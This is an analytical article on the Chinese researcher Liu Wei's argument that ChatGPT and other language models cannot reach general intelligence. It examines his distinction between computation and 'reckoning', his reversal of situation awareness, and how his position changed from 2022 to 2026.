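# Liu Wei's critique of ChatGPT and large language models as a path to AGI

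## Liu Wei and his theory of intelligence

Liu Wei (刘伟) is a Chinese researcher in human–machine interaction at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT). He disputes that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, and the programs that followed it can lead to general intelligence. His objection rests on a theory of intelligence that mostly predates ChatGPT.

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to answer requests. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes ChatGPT's training as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then a stage that uses rewards and penalties. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A program that plays chess better than anyone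 alive but can do nothing else is not AGI. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold.

Liu took his doctorate at Beihang University in man–machine–environment system engineering, a field that treats operator, equipment and surroundings as a single design problem. In the preface to his first English book, *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* (2023), Liu writes that his unease about machine learning began when he returned from a visit to Cambridge in October 2013. By 2016 he was a professor at BUPT's automation school and director of its Human–Machine Interaction and Cognitive Engineering Laboratory. Cognitive engineering designs equipment around how people perceive, think and decide. He now gives his title as specially appointed research fellow at the university's School of Intelligent Engineering and Automation. His author page on the bookseller Everand, *Wei Liu*, also lists him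 as a member of the AI group of a security centre at Tsinghua University and vice-chairman of the cognitive branch of China's command-and-control association. Many of his examples come from the military.

His books include *Questioning Artificial Intelligence: From Cambridge to Beijing* (追问人工智能, 2019) and *Human–Machine Fusion: Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (人机融合, 2021). The 2023 Elsevier volume appears to be an English version of the 2021 book, since it has the same subtitle and Tsinghua University Press, which published the Chinese book, holds the copyright. He then wrote *Human–Machine–Environment System Intelligence* (人机环境系统智能, 2024) with Tan Wenhui and Liu Xin. His 2025 book on the fusion of human, machine and environment has a subtitle about the possibility of surpassing human intelligence.

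Liu also writes for a general audience. CGTN, the international channel of China's state broadcaster, introduces him as a special commentator on current affairs. *Science and Technology Daily* printed an English column by Liu, *Understanding Human-Machine Intelligence*, on 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release. In it, Liu (2022) already locates intelligence in the interaction of humans, objects and environment, though he does not mention ChatGPT.

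### An ability of the whole system

The fullest recent version of the theory is *关于智能的思考* ("Thoughts on intelligence"), a seven-page commentary published in *Science & Technology Review* in March 2026. It is a conceptual essay with no experiment or formal model. Liu (2026) defines intelligence as an adaptive ability that emerges when people, machines and their environment interact. Emergence means that a whole has abilities its parts lack. The ability works by processing information, and it serves to respond to changing surroundings, optimise goals and solve problems.

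Liu distinguishes three levels of intelligence. People contribute cognition and decision, such as reasoning and creative work, while machines execute by running algorithms and processing data. The third level is a "system wisdom" that arises when people interact with machines and their environment. Liu's examples are a team that works well together and an intelligent traffic network.

By this definition, a program on its own has only the second level, so part of the question about language models is settled before any are tested. Readers who consider intelligence a capacity of a single agent need not accept the definition. Liu defends it by arguing that human intelligence grows out of three kinds of interaction: with oneself, through reflection; with other people, through language and culture; and with things, through tools. He cites the psychologists Jean Piaget, who held that children build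 concepts by acting on their surroundings, and Lev Vygotsky, who held that children take over language and symbols from adults. His main evidence is the "wolf child", a human raised among wolves who learns to read the pack's signals and avoid danger but doesn't acquire language or a grasp of social rules. Liu concludes from this that intelligence is neither a product of the isolated brain nor an inherent property of human beings.

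Liu's conclusion goes further than the wolf-child example supports. A wolf child would show that people need company to *develop* language and abstract thought, but not that these abilities, once developed, exist only between people, since a castaway can still do arithmetic. Liu also names no particular child, and the source he cites for the passage is a 2009 survey of cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the mind.

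### Computation and reckoning

Liu divides intelligence into two sides. One is computation (计算, *jisuan*), the ability to reach a definite conclusion from given information within a framework of rules or algorithms. He lists three features of computation: it follows rules; it is determinate, so anyone who knows the input and the rules can predict the output; and it is logical, in that each step follows from the one before. His clearest examples are doing a sum and running a program, and he also counts deep learning, the technique behind language models, as computation.

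Reckoning (算计, *suanji*) works without fixed rules or steps. Liu describes it as flexible, because it uses analogy and intuition to apply a solution from one field to another. It also involves creativity, meaning new ideas or plans that go beyond the given data, and the ability to cope with uncertainty when information is incomplete or the situation keeps changing. Someone deciding a company's strategy, for example, uses figures and models, but also experience and a feel for how the market is moving.

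In everyday Chinese, to *suanji* (算计) someone is to plot against them. Liu keeps this sense in his account of reckoning, which he says includes guessing how others will react, weighing interests and hiding one's real intentions, and sometimes takes cunning. The wordplay is hard to translate into English because *jisuan* and *suanji* are the same two characters in opposite order. Liu combines them as 计算计 (*jisuanji*), which is pronounced like the ordinary word for a computer except for the last tone.

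His English renderings of *suanji* vary. In the 2023 book he left *suanji* and *jisuanji* untranslated and described *suanji* as top-down and non-rational. *浅析对智能的误解与新智能的建构* ("On the Misunderstanding of Intelligence and the Construction of New Intelligence") (Liu, 2024) lists "reckoning (scheming)" among its keywords. The English abstract of *Thoughts on intelligence* (Liu, 2026) uses "calculative rationality", which is unfortunate because an English reader will take it to mean what he opposes to *suanji*.

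The pair of terms goes back at least to 2016. Liu's article on the future of strong AI, *关于人工智能若干重要问题的思考* ("On Some Important Issues about Artificial Intelligence"), set objective processes such as computation and perception beside subjective ones, including reckoning, motive and guesswork. At the time, he expected a future strong AI to include both.

Liu calls the relation between the two sides the duality of computation and reckoning (计算计二象性), after the wave–particle duality of light. He holds that intelligence always has both and shows one or the other depending on the situation, just as water is liquid at one temperature and solid at another. Structured tasks bring out computation, while ambiguous tasks bring out reckoning. Each also turns into the other over time. For example, a chess player starts by memorising recorded games and eventually develops a feel for the board.

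Liu argues that mathematics is only part of intelligence, which also includes something beyond computation. He says Newton needed both the mathematics of planetary motion and the intuition that came with the falling apple. He also cites Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Liu observes that people who meet the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") do not get stuck in a loop. They recognize the kind of contradiction from context and move on, which he counts as reckoning.

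Gödel's theorem, which limits what formal systems can prove, does not support so strong a conclusion. A person's ability to shrug off a paradox is no evidence that the brain does so by means that no rules could describe. Liu also accepts that the boundary between computation and reckoning can move. He expects future mathematics to allow vagueness and even contradiction, and he sees non-classical logics and fuzzy sets (in which a statement can be partly true) as steps towards reckoning. If mathematics can approach reckoning in this way, some of what he calls reckoning is just what nobody has formalised yet. In one passage he even credits deep-learning models with reckoning when they handle unfamiliar tasks, although earlier in the same section he writes that AI has so far studied only the computable side.

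### Facts and values

In *人机环境系统智能* ("Human–machine–environment system intelligence"), a chapter of the 2025 book, Liu also distinguishes facts, which can be confirmed or refuted, from values, which depend on people's beliefs and culture. He ties computation to facts and reckoning to values. Computation applies mathematics and logic to objective data and yields an objective result. Reckoning is planning for a purpose, which rests on some value or interest that the planner wants to secure.

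Liu takes up a question from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, whether one can derive a value from facts alone. In the 2023 book, he calls it a key point for combining human and machine intelligence and a possible breakthrough point for strong AI. In the 2025 chapter, he answers cautiously that facts and values have no direct connection but can have an indirect one. His example is that the judgement that killing is wrong may rest partly on the fact that people need a peaceful and stable society to survive.

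Liu is just as cautious about computation and reckoning themselves. He says they sometimes work in sequence, with computation preparing the data that reckoning then acts on. In other cases, he says, reckoning can be regarded as a process of computation itself, only with more concrete material. This is a large concession, because a critic who wants to place reckoning beyond the reach of machines needs a difference in kind, and Liu describes something closer to a difference in subject matter.

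### Situation awareness and its reversal

The theory's other pair of terms comes from Liu's research field. The standard account of situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley set out in the 1980s and 1990s with pilots in mind, has three levels. At the first, a person perceives the relevant elements of the surroundings, as when a pilot sees another aircraft and reads the altimeter. At the second, the person understands what these elements mean together, such as that the two aircraft are converging. At the third, projection, the pilot judges that they will meet within a minute unless one turns.

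Chinese engineers translate "situation awareness" as 态势感知, and Liu defines each character separately in the 2025 chapter. 态 is the state of a thing at a given moment, 势 is the possibility that it will pass to another state, 感 is the response to a stimulus, and 知 is the understanding of what one has sensed. He swaps the characters within each half to get 势态知感, which he translates as "positional sensemaking". The new order puts tendency before state and knowing before sensing. This fits his 2023 description of *suanji* as top-down processing, in which a person first grasps where things are heading and then looks at the details in that light.

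The reversal also splits up Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Liu limits situation awareness to perceiving and understanding the current state from sensor data, and assigns it to computation. He moves projection, which Endsley counted as the highest level of situation awareness, to positional sensemaking and so to reckoning. In 2026 he wrote that the essence of the duality is a dynamic balance between grasping the current state exactly and anticipating flexibly what comes next.

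He illustrates this with a battlefield. Radar, satellites and other sensors locate both sides and report the weather. This is situation awareness, and a machine can do it by rule. The commander then considers what the enemy is likely to do, how the weather may change and what the terrain will allow, and adjusts the tactics. Suppose the sensors show the position and perhaps the size of an enemy column at a river crossing. The commander has to judge whether the enemy means to cross there or to draw defenders away from another crossing. That judgment depends on the enemy's aims and habits, and on what the enemy expects the defenders to believe. The everyday sense of 算计, "scheming", fits here because each side is trying to outwit the other.

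But the example contains two different judgements. The enemy's intention is a hidden fact, and events will soon show whether the commander guessed it correctly. Whether holding the crossing is worth the lives that will be lost is a question of value, which no later event settles in the same way. Liu classes both as reckoning. A machine could become very good at the first kind of judgement without having any values, and some of his other examples of positional sensemaking suggest this. In these, computers predict the weather from a climate model and the course of an illness from a patient's data.

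### Dividing the work between people and machines

Liu proposes combining the two kinds of intelligence because each fails on its own. He argues in 2026 that a system that relies only on data and rules cannot cope with complex and uncertain conditions, while people who rely only on intuition and experience easily misjudge. In a human–machine–environment system, the machine should therefore process the data and the human should judge value.

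The 2022 newspaper column gives the most concrete version, following a decision from input to output. At the input, the system combines objective sensor data with people's subjective perceptions. It then combines the machine's calculations with human understanding of the information. At the output, people compare the result with their values before they decide. In Liu's battlefield example, this would mean combining the commander's impressions with the radar data, having officers and software analyze them together, and leaving the final choice to a human.

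Liu does not expect the division to stay fixed. He wrote in that column that humans now set the main direction and machines handle the fine detail, but that in future machines might also steer in non-critical matters and people might take over some of the exacting work. The 2025 chapter describes a later stage in which neural interfaces link human consciousness with computers, followed by one in which human and machine have merged into a single agent that learns and evolves by itself. The split between machine data and human value applies to the period before that.

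## What he says language models lack

Liu's main charge, made in the 2026 article, is that AI research has studied only the computable side of intelligence and has neglected reckoning. He adds in brackets that it may also have been unable to study reckoning, and he does not choose between the two explanations. The difference matters for AGI because researchers could start studying reckoning now if they have merely neglected it, but if their methods cannot be used to study it, larger versions of today's programs won't achieve it either.

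That article does not mention ChatGPT or any other language model. In his 2024 article on the misunderstanding of intelligence, however, Liu writes that many people who have used GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, or OpenAI's video generator Sora still find them badly lacking. He says this is because intelligence has many causes and dimensions, so no single discipline and no number of equations can deal with it. Users' disappointment is weak evidence for this, since an unfinished product could disappoint them as well as a mistaken approach could.

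He makes a more specific case in his writing on AI in general, covering understanding, grounding, intention and value judgement. Applying that case to language models is an inference, but a small one, because he counts deep learning as computation.

### Understanding

In the preface to his 2023 book, Liu distinguishes external input, which arrives through the eyes, ears and body, from internal input, which includes thinking, reflection, understanding and meaning. He writes that AI solves only the external problems. Because language combines both kinds of input, his view suggests that training on text gives language models the words, which are the external part of language, but not what the people who wrote them had in mind.

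Liu illustrates what happens on the inside with how easily people get past the liar paradox. He connects this with Gödel's theorem and argues that intelligence is an open system that can handle contradictions without being complete.

His wording of the theorem leaves out the condition that the system must be *consistent*, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. People contradict themselves, and a language model may assert something in one conversation and deny it in the next. The model's arithmetic follows exact rules, but the sentences it produces are not theorems. Alan Turing answered a similar objection in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He granted that any given machine will fail to answer some questions correctly, but replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too.

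The paradox does not trap a language model in a loop either, because the program does a fixed amount of calculation for each word of its reply and then goes on to the next. A chatbot given the liar sentence will usually name the paradox and explain it. Liu could answer that the chatbot is only repeating what philosophers have written, whereas a child who has never heard of the paradox can laugh at it. This is a better argument than the one from Gödel, but it requires a way to tell understanding from repetition.

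Yuan Yulin, a linguist at the University of Macau, tested ChatGPT with puzzles called Winograd schemas in *如何测试ChatGPT的语义理解与常识推理水平？* ("How to test ChatGPT's semantic understanding and common-sense reasoning", 2024). A standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. A program may find the right answer from statistical links between words, so Yuan wrote sentence pairs designed to avoid this bias. ChatGPT came close to human level on them. For sentences of this type, at least, repetition is a poor explanation of its performance. Yuan nonetheless holds that a language model cannot understand language through experience as people do. He bases this on the embodied simulation hypothesis, according to which people understand words partly by re-enacting what they have seen, felt and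 done.

### Grounding

Grounding is the connection between words and the things, actions and experiences they are about. Liu comes closest to discussing it in his newspaper column of 1 December 2022, where he lists two "fatal shortcomings" of AI research: to "equate mathematics with logic" and to "confuse symbols with objects". He doesn't explain either phrase there. The second probably means that a program can use the word "river" correctly without any experience of rivers.

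In 2026 Liu develops the point through the example of the wolf child, and he supports his conclusion with Marx's remark that the human essence is the sum of social relations. Reports of such children are unreliable. In the best-known case, the missionary Joseph Singh claimed to have taken two girls, Amala and Kamala, from a wolves' den in Bengal in 1920. The story rests largely on Singh's diary, and the French surgeon Serge Aroles, who searched the archives, concluded that it was a hoax. Other sceptics have suggested that some supposed wolf children were disabled children whose families had abandoned them.

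Liu's conclusion that language develops between people does not depend on his wolf example. The case of deaf children in Nicaragua is better evidence for it. They had grown up with only home-made gestures, and developed a full sign language after new schools brought them together from the late 1970s.

A harder problem is that the wolf child and the language model have opposite deficits. The child has a body and contact with the physical world but no language or human culture, while the model has no body and trains almost entirely on an enormous quantity of human writing. The wolf child is therefore evidence only that human intelligence needs other people. To apply the example to language models, Liu has to rely on his wider claim that human intelligence also needs interaction with things.

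In *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What exactly did ChatGPT and other language models get right?"), the same linguist, Yuan (2025), disputes that contact with things is necessary. He rejects the comparison with the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. He prefers Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. He compares text to those shadows and argues that a language model can reconstruct an approximate model of the world from it. After examining sentences with "table" and "hungry", he concludes that training text contains enough to learn how people deal with objects and sensations. This is plausible, since people write about putting plates on tables, bumping into tables in the dark, and getting irritable when they have not eaten.

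Liu's best answer is that the text is informative only because people with bodies wrote it, so a language model's grounding is second-hand. That seems right, but second-hand grounding may be enough for many tasks. People blind from birth, for example, learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue. Liu would have to name a task for which this kind of knowledge isn't enough, and the 2026 article doesn't include one.

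### Intention

Liu describes reckoning as often being action with a purpose or motive rather than pure logical inference. In the 2023 preface, he explains why he thinks machines have no purposes of their own. He distinguishes a *function*, the useful effect of a lifeless thing such as a hammer, a car or a robot, from an *ability*, which a living being shows when it takes the initiative and completes a task. He writes that people are disappointed with AI because they mistake functions for abilities. His example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. However strong it becomes, it only computes how to reach a goal that people gave it, which is to hold more of the board than its opponent.

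He also argues that machine-written poems are no proof that a machine can put feelings into words. The programs choose words from existing poems and combine them by rule, so the verses are always "beautiful". He thinks it is hard to express in logical rules how people show weakness to gain the initiative, or apologise when they realise they have given offence, and he writes that AlphaGo can never have such feelings.

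Some of these examples have held up better than others. Chatbots often apologise, so a program can produce the behaviour, whether or not it feels sorry. The distinction between function and ability has a different weakness. If only living things can have abilities, the definition rules out machines however well they perform.

Developers set the goals of a language model's training, and users set its tasks. But people didn't choose their basic drives either, since these come from evolution and upbringing. Liu could reply that the origin of a goal matters less than having something at stake. If a chatbot's advice ruins a friendship, the user loses a friend. People do differ from today's programs in this way, but it is less clear that the difference limits what programs can do, since a surgeon with no personal stake in a patient's recovery may still operate well. The usual definition of AGI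 concerns abilities.

### Value judgement

In the 2023 preface, Liu calls AI "unintelligent" because it has visible facts but no usable value. Later in the book, he quotes the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who held that the sense of right and wrong is wisdom, and says the essence of intelligence is telling right from wrong. In the 2022 column, Liu doubts that anyone can build ethics into a machine and says such "ethical design" is more like science fiction than science.

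In the 2026 article, Liu uses the white lie as an example of logic rather than ethics. Classical logic treats every statement as either true or false and allows no contradictions. Liu points out that other logics relax these rules, and says that people naturally use them when they accept a well-meant lie.

But accepting a white lie involves no contradiction. Someone who thinks a present is ugly and says it is lovely is knowingly saying something they don't believe. "Lying is usually wrong, but it is all right here" is a rule with an exception, and computer scientists have built formal systems for such rules since around 1980. Liu's point is stronger if he leaves logic out of it. A person in this situation needs a sense of how much honesty matters compared with kindness, to this listener on this occasion, and no list of facts can provide that.

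### A white lie, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot: "My sister spent all winter knitting me a sweater and I think it's ugly. Should I tell her I love it?"

The program first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. In *ChatGPT 等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵* ("The language processing mechanisms of ChatGPT and other large models"), Yuan (2024) traces these vectors to distributional semantics, the idea that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words that appear around it. "Sweater" and "cardigan" occur in similar sentences, so training gives them similar vectors.

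The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight based on how much it matters to the current one. The weights add up to one, and attention mixes information from those tokens into the current vector in these proportions. The vector for "it" can take up information from "sweater", and the one for "her" from "sister". A further set of calculations, called a feed-forward network, then processes each vector separately. Yuan describes how the two mechanisms together track the grammatical and semantic relations between words and pass them on.

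From the last vector, the program calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

If the reply so far reads "You could tell her", the word "how" might get a probability of 0.4, "that" 0.3 and "you" 0.1 (these figures are invented). The program draws one of the words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Many current chatbots write out reasoning in the same way before they answer.

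Nothing so far explains the tact of the answer, which will probably advise praising the work and thought behind the sweater without claiming to love it. Some of that tact comes from the training text, in which people discuss such situations at length, and the rest comes from later training. Qin, Du and colleagues (2024) describe two methods of later training in *ChatGPT的工作原理、关键技术及未来发展趋势* ("ChatGPT's working principles, key technologies and future trends"). In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They attribute several of ChatGPT's faults, including factual errors, to its generating text by probability.

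Liu has not discussed such a case, but the gaps he would find are fairly clear. The program has processed "ugly" and "all winter" without ever having received a present or spent months making one (grounding). It relates the words to each other correctly, but in Liu's terms this is external processing, with no one inside who sees what the sister hopes to hear (understanding). It has no relationship with her to protect (intention). Its reply is tactful rather than blunt because people judged other answers to other questions, so the values in the reply are theirs (value judgement). In Liu's division of labour, the chatbot could set out the options and their likely effects, and the brother or sister who asked would decide.

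The last gap is the most telling, but it is open to dispute. Children also learn how to weigh honesty against kindness from other people's approval and disapproval. Liu would say that a grown child can look at this sister, notice that she already doubts the colour, and revise the rule on the spot, while the chatbot has only the message to go on. But a newspaper's advice columnist has only a reader's letter, and readers don't conclude that the columnist has no values. The columnist, unlike the program, has lived a life in which presents and sisters have mattered, so the argument returns to grounding.

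### Emergence

Many people who expect AGI from language models rely on emergence. Chen Zhuo and Chen Yunsong, sociologists at Nanjing University, write in *大模型时代* ("The age of large models", 2026) that emergence occurs when a model reaches a certain size and gains abilities that smaller models lack and that look like human intelligence. The argument is that if size has produced abilities that nobody designed, more size might produce general intelligence.

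Liu accepts emergence but says it occurs in the interaction of people, machines and their surroundings. In a 2024 article with Zou Yangyang and Sun Weiyi, he calls this interaction the basis on which an intelligent system runs and develops. His other 2024 article lists data, better algorithms, theory and the needs of society among the things that shape intelligence. He adds that developing intelligent technology involves more than large-scale data processing and pattern recognition. It follows that enlarging the model alone would not be enough.

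Others doubt the claim about size for different reasons. TechTalks' *Are LLMs truly intelligent?* (2025) describes a paper in which researchers from the Santa Fe Institute and the Johns Hopkins School of Medicine argue that people may be mistaking impressive performance for emergent intelligence. Their criticism concerns what happens inside the model, and one could accept it without sharing Liu's view of where intelligence resides.

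The two kinds of emergence can also coexist. A flock has patterns that no single bird has, and each bird has abilities that its cells lack. The joint intelligence of teams of people and machines doesn't prevent a large network from acquiring general intelligence of its own. Liu's conclusion depends on the premise that intelligence can emerge only at the level of the whole system, which he gets from his definition.

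People write a language model's training text, judge its answers, and use it, increasingly to operate other software. ChatGPT and its users therefore form a human–machine–environment system in Liu's sense, and a larger model could make that system more intelligent. Liu could reply that this supports him, since the intelligence would belong to the whole system and not to the program. But if the program could carry on without people, it would be hard to maintain that the intelligence was never in it.

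### Could anything count against the thesis?

Liu defines computation as predictable. A language model follows rules from beginning to end, yet its developers cannot predict its answers. One reason is that the model picks each word partly at random, though developers can switch this off. The other is that the calculation uses billions of numbers, and nobody knows a shorter way to get the answer than running the program.

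In the 2023 preface, Liu gives a finer scale, on which automation turns determinate input into determinate output, AI does so only partly, and intelligence has uncertain input, uncertain output and processing that nobody can program. Language models have moved some way along this scale if judged by output alone. Liu could still point to a difference in processing, because a copy of the program given the same input and the same random numbers will in principle give the same answer, whereas nobody can run a person twice. This is true, but it may show only that people are hard to copy, and it leaves open whether the brain also works by rules.

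The more serious worry is that reckoning might mean whatever nobody has formalised yet. Whenever a program succeeded at a task that had seemed to need reckoning, Liu could then reclassify the task as computation, and no success would count against him. His own chess example invites this move. He counts a player's feel for the board as reckoning, but programs have beaten the best human players since 1997, so either those programs reckon or strong chess does not require reckoning.

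His 2025 chapter adds to the difficulty. Liu partly endorses the zoologist Rupert Riedl's remark that algorithms are too simple for our world, then explains that harder problems call for more advanced and complex algorithms. An engineer who expects to build AGI could agree with all of this, and would welcome Liu's concession that reckoning is sometimes a process of computation.

Liu could treat the duality as a definition, or as advice on how to design systems that people and machines share. It would then be safe from refutation, but it could no longer support a forecast that language models will fall short of AGI. Alternatively, he could specify in advance what reckoning does that computation cannot. His writing suggests a test, since he holds that data and rules alone cannot cope with complex and uncertain conditions. If he is right, a person working with a machine should keep doing better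 than the machine alone on tasks under those conditions, however large the model becomes. A long run of contrary results would count against his view.

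## How his assessment changed from 2023 to 2026

Liu's published view of AI changed very little between 2023 and 2026. He became less absolute about the boundary between human and machine intelligence, but none of his dated texts shows that a particular model changed his mind. AI developed quickly, and his texts could take several months to appear in print, so they may not reflect the state of AI when they were published.

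### Before ChatGPT and in 2023

In his newspaper column of 1 December 2022, Liu wrote that there is an "uncrossable boundary" between human intelligence and AI because AI is logical, while human intelligence is not necessarily so. He also said that AI cannot adapt to changes. Given its date, the column reflects his view before ChatGPT.

But the column opens more cautiously. Liu describes a "great gap" between AI and human intelligence and links it to the existing mathematical system and the way engineers design hardware and software. If the gap depends on existing mathematics, new mathematics might close it. The column therefore treats some limits of AI as permanent and others as possibly temporary.

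No dated comment by Liu on ChatGPT from early 2023 has surfaced, though he may well have commented on WeChat, in the press or on the ScienceNet blogging site. His 2023 book is weak evidence of his view at the time, since its text probably dates from 2021. It does show that he was already thinking about combining people and machines into something stronger, since in one section he calls strong AI a "handshake" between human wisdom and AI.

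Liu was not alone in 2023 in doubting that ChatGPT was AGI. *A brief analysis of ChatGPT* (2023), a Chinese survey finished in the week OpenAI released GPT-4, reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months and might become one of the greatest achievements in computing. The survey still concludes that ChatGPT had not reached strong AI. Liu would have agreed, but his reason was different. He argued that AI deals only with the computable side of intelligence.

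In mid-2023, he published an eleven-page article in *Science & Technology Review* called 人机智能的分界 ("The boundary between human and machine intelligence"). The title shares the column's theme, but it isn't clear from the title whether he still thought nobody could cross the boundary, or whether he discussed ChatGPT. In 2026, Liu cites this article and a later one for the statement that the meaning and scope of intelligence keep changing as science and technology develop. That would fit a movable boundary better than a fixed one, but a citation three years later is weak evidence of what he argued in 2023.

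### GPT and Sora in 2024

Liu's 2024 article on the misunderstanding of intelligence is the clearest example of him commenting on particular products. He reports users' disappointment with GPT and Sora but does not specify which version of GPT. The article appeared in the journal's second issue of 2024, when GPT-4 was about a year old and many users of the free version of ChatGPT still had GPT-3.5.

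Liu's mention of Sora is odd because only a small group of testers and artists could have used it when he was writing. OpenAI showed videos made with Sora in February 2024 but did not open it to the public until December. Liu was probably reacting to those videos, or to what others said about them, so his remark about users can apply only to GPT.

Liu limits his observation that GPT disappoints people to the present ("目前"), but his explanation, that equations cannot deal with intelligence, would also apply to later models built in the same way. If he is right, those models should disappoint people too, whereas complaints should fade if GPT was merely unfinished.

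Liu lists reasoning first among the further abilities that he says intelligent technology needs, followed by learning, decision-making and creation. A few months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Liu's theory treats step-by-step logical reasoning as part of computation, so he could accept that o1 reasons well and still hold that it lacks the other side of intelligence.

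His next article, *Intelligence that spans disciplines, fields, cultures, and civilizations*, written with Zou Yangyang and Sun Weiyi, came out in December 2024, after o1. But the journal received it on 6 March 2024 and they had revised it by 16 April, around the time of his remark about GPT and Sora. It therefore cannot show how he reacted to reasoning models.

Liu, Zou and Sun sound more generous towards AI than Liu did in the preface to his 2023 book, where he called it "unintelligent". They divide intelligence into an advanced and an ordinary part. They count deep learning and natural language processing as advanced, and basic pattern recognition and data processing as ordinary. They also write that different agents have different types of intelligence, which allows for a machine type.

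This is probably a difference in wording. "Advanced" here describes how complex a technology is, and a complex technology can still lack values and understanding. The three authors also hold that intelligence has both a mathematical and a non-mathematical part, as Liu's theory requires. They call humans the most creative and adaptable species on earth, but that compares people with other animals, not with machines.

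### The 2025 book and its four stages

Tsinghua University Press typeset Liu's chapter on human–machine–environment intelligence in April 2025, but its survey of current technology could have been written several years earlier. He lists speech recognition, translation, text classification and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) as achievements in language processing, and mentions smart speakers and online shopping recommendations. He does not list programs that hold a conversation or write an essay, although hundreds of millions of people were using them by then. The survey therefore gives little indication of what he thought of the models of 2025.

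His complaints about AI are also milder here than in the newspaper column. He writes that deep learning needs a lot of training data and is very sensitive to noise and variation. The other obstacles he names are inaccurate or expensive sensors, privacy and security, interface design, and unsettled legal and ethical questions. Engineers and legislators could work on all of these. One of his remedies is better algorithms trained on massive amounts of data, which is roughly what the developers of language models were already doing.

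In the same chapter, Liu sketches how people and machines might grow together in four stages:

1. In traditional cooperation, each does its own tasks, and they communicate through a simple interface.
2. In collaboration, they combine their strengths. In a factory, for example, machines take over repetitive work while people do what needs flexibility and creativity.
3. In fusion, they begin to form a new kind of agent. Liu's example is a neural interface through which human consciousness and computer intelligence exchange information directly.
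4. In full integration, the two have merged completely, and the resulting agent can learn and evolve by itself, so that its intelligence keeps rising.

He gives no dates for the stages and does not explain how the third would lead to the fourth. He says only that it will take continued innovation and practical experiment.

The agent that improves itself in the fourth stage is partly human, so this stage is not a forecast of AGI, even though the book's subtitle speaks of surpassing human intelligence. A language model running on its own would not be at any of the four stages, however capable it was. The sketch therefore agrees with his theory, and its basic idea already appears in the 2023 book as the "handshake". The final stage creates a problem for his division of labour, because once human and machine have merged, no separate human remains to judge values. Liu lists the allocation of responsibility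 among the unsolved legal and ethical questions but does not propose an answer.

Liu also writes in the chapter that reckoning is sometimes a process of computation, which is less of a concession in context than it appears. He is discussing "topological relations", meaning the ways things connect. He first says that computation and reckoning have no direct relation of this kind, but can be connected by extending the concepts and by association. He then describes reckoning as practical problem-solving that has to take account of actual data, procedures and results. Elsewhere he uses "reckoning" to mean planning in the service of some value. A firm working out its delivery routes is reckoning in the practical sense, and a computer can help with that. Whether the firm should put its drivers' safety ahead of speed is a question for reckoning in the other sense, and Liu does not say there that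 a computer could decide it. His wording is loose, and it would be unfair to treat it as an admission that machines can reckon.

### Reasoning models and the 2026 article

*Science & Technology Review* received Liu's "Thoughts on intelligence" on 11 March 2025, when reasoning models were already big news in China. The news site Huanqiu, in *锚定AI普惠“新坐标”* (2025), reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its open model DeepSeek-R1 in January, on the opening day of the World Economic Forum meeting. According to Huanqiu, R1 came close to o1's performance at a lower cost, after large-scale reinforcement learning with very little labelled data. Automatic checks of R1's reasoning replaced the people who had rated ChatGPT's answers.

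Liu's theory ought to explain R1's reasoning ability, which Huanqiu described as having emerged spontaneously. Huanqiu used the same Chinese word for emergence (涌现) that Liu uses for what happens between people, machines and their environment. DeepSeek's engineers chose the problems and the scoring but did not write out the steps R1 uses to solve the problems. Liu could answer that R1 still runs on fixed mathematical rules, so all of this is computation. Or he could say that the engineers, the problems and the model formed a system in which the ability emerged.

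He gives neither answer. His article mentions no reasoning model or AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with other software), though he revised it on 25 October 2025 and so had seven more months to add one. Six of the eleven works he cites are his own, and the other five deal with systems science, the philosophy of science, cognitive architectures and consciousness. He therefore cites no research on current AI to support his claim that it has studied only the computable side of intelligence.

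Later in the same article, Liu appears to say the opposite. He writes that a deep-learning model relies heavily on computing power for specific tasks, but that "its" reckoning shows a flexible ability to reason when it handles new and unknown tasks. He compares this with a human expert who diagnoses partly from a manual and partly from experience.

The two statements would be consistent if researchers had studied only computation but had unintentionally built models that developed some reckoning. Believing this would be a major change for Liu, because he would be crediting a program by itself with the part of intelligence he usually reserves for people, but he does not draw that conclusion. He is also unlikely to have been responding to R1 or any other recent model, since the source he cites for the comparison with the expert is his own 2019 book.

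Liu makes a similar slip when discussing positional sensemaking, which he assigns to reckoning. He describes a traffic system that combines traffic and weather forecasts with information about special events and then adjusts its controls. Yet in the same part of the article, he assigns data processing to the machine and reckoning to people. He doesn't resolve this contradiction, which arises because he uses "reckoning" for both forecasts and value judgements.

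The journal printed the article in March 2026, but Liu made his last dated revision in October 2025, so it cannot cover the models released in 2026. Anyone who quotes it as his verdict on today's AI is relying on a text that was more than a year old by December 2026 and contained little about the AI of its own time.

### How much changed

The clearest change is in how Liu describes the boundary, which he called uncrossable in the 2022 column. In the 2026 article, he says computation and reckoning can pass into each other, and he leaves open whether AI research is unable to study reckoning or has merely ignored it. An engineer could read the 2026 version as a research programme, which would be hard if the boundary were uncrossable.

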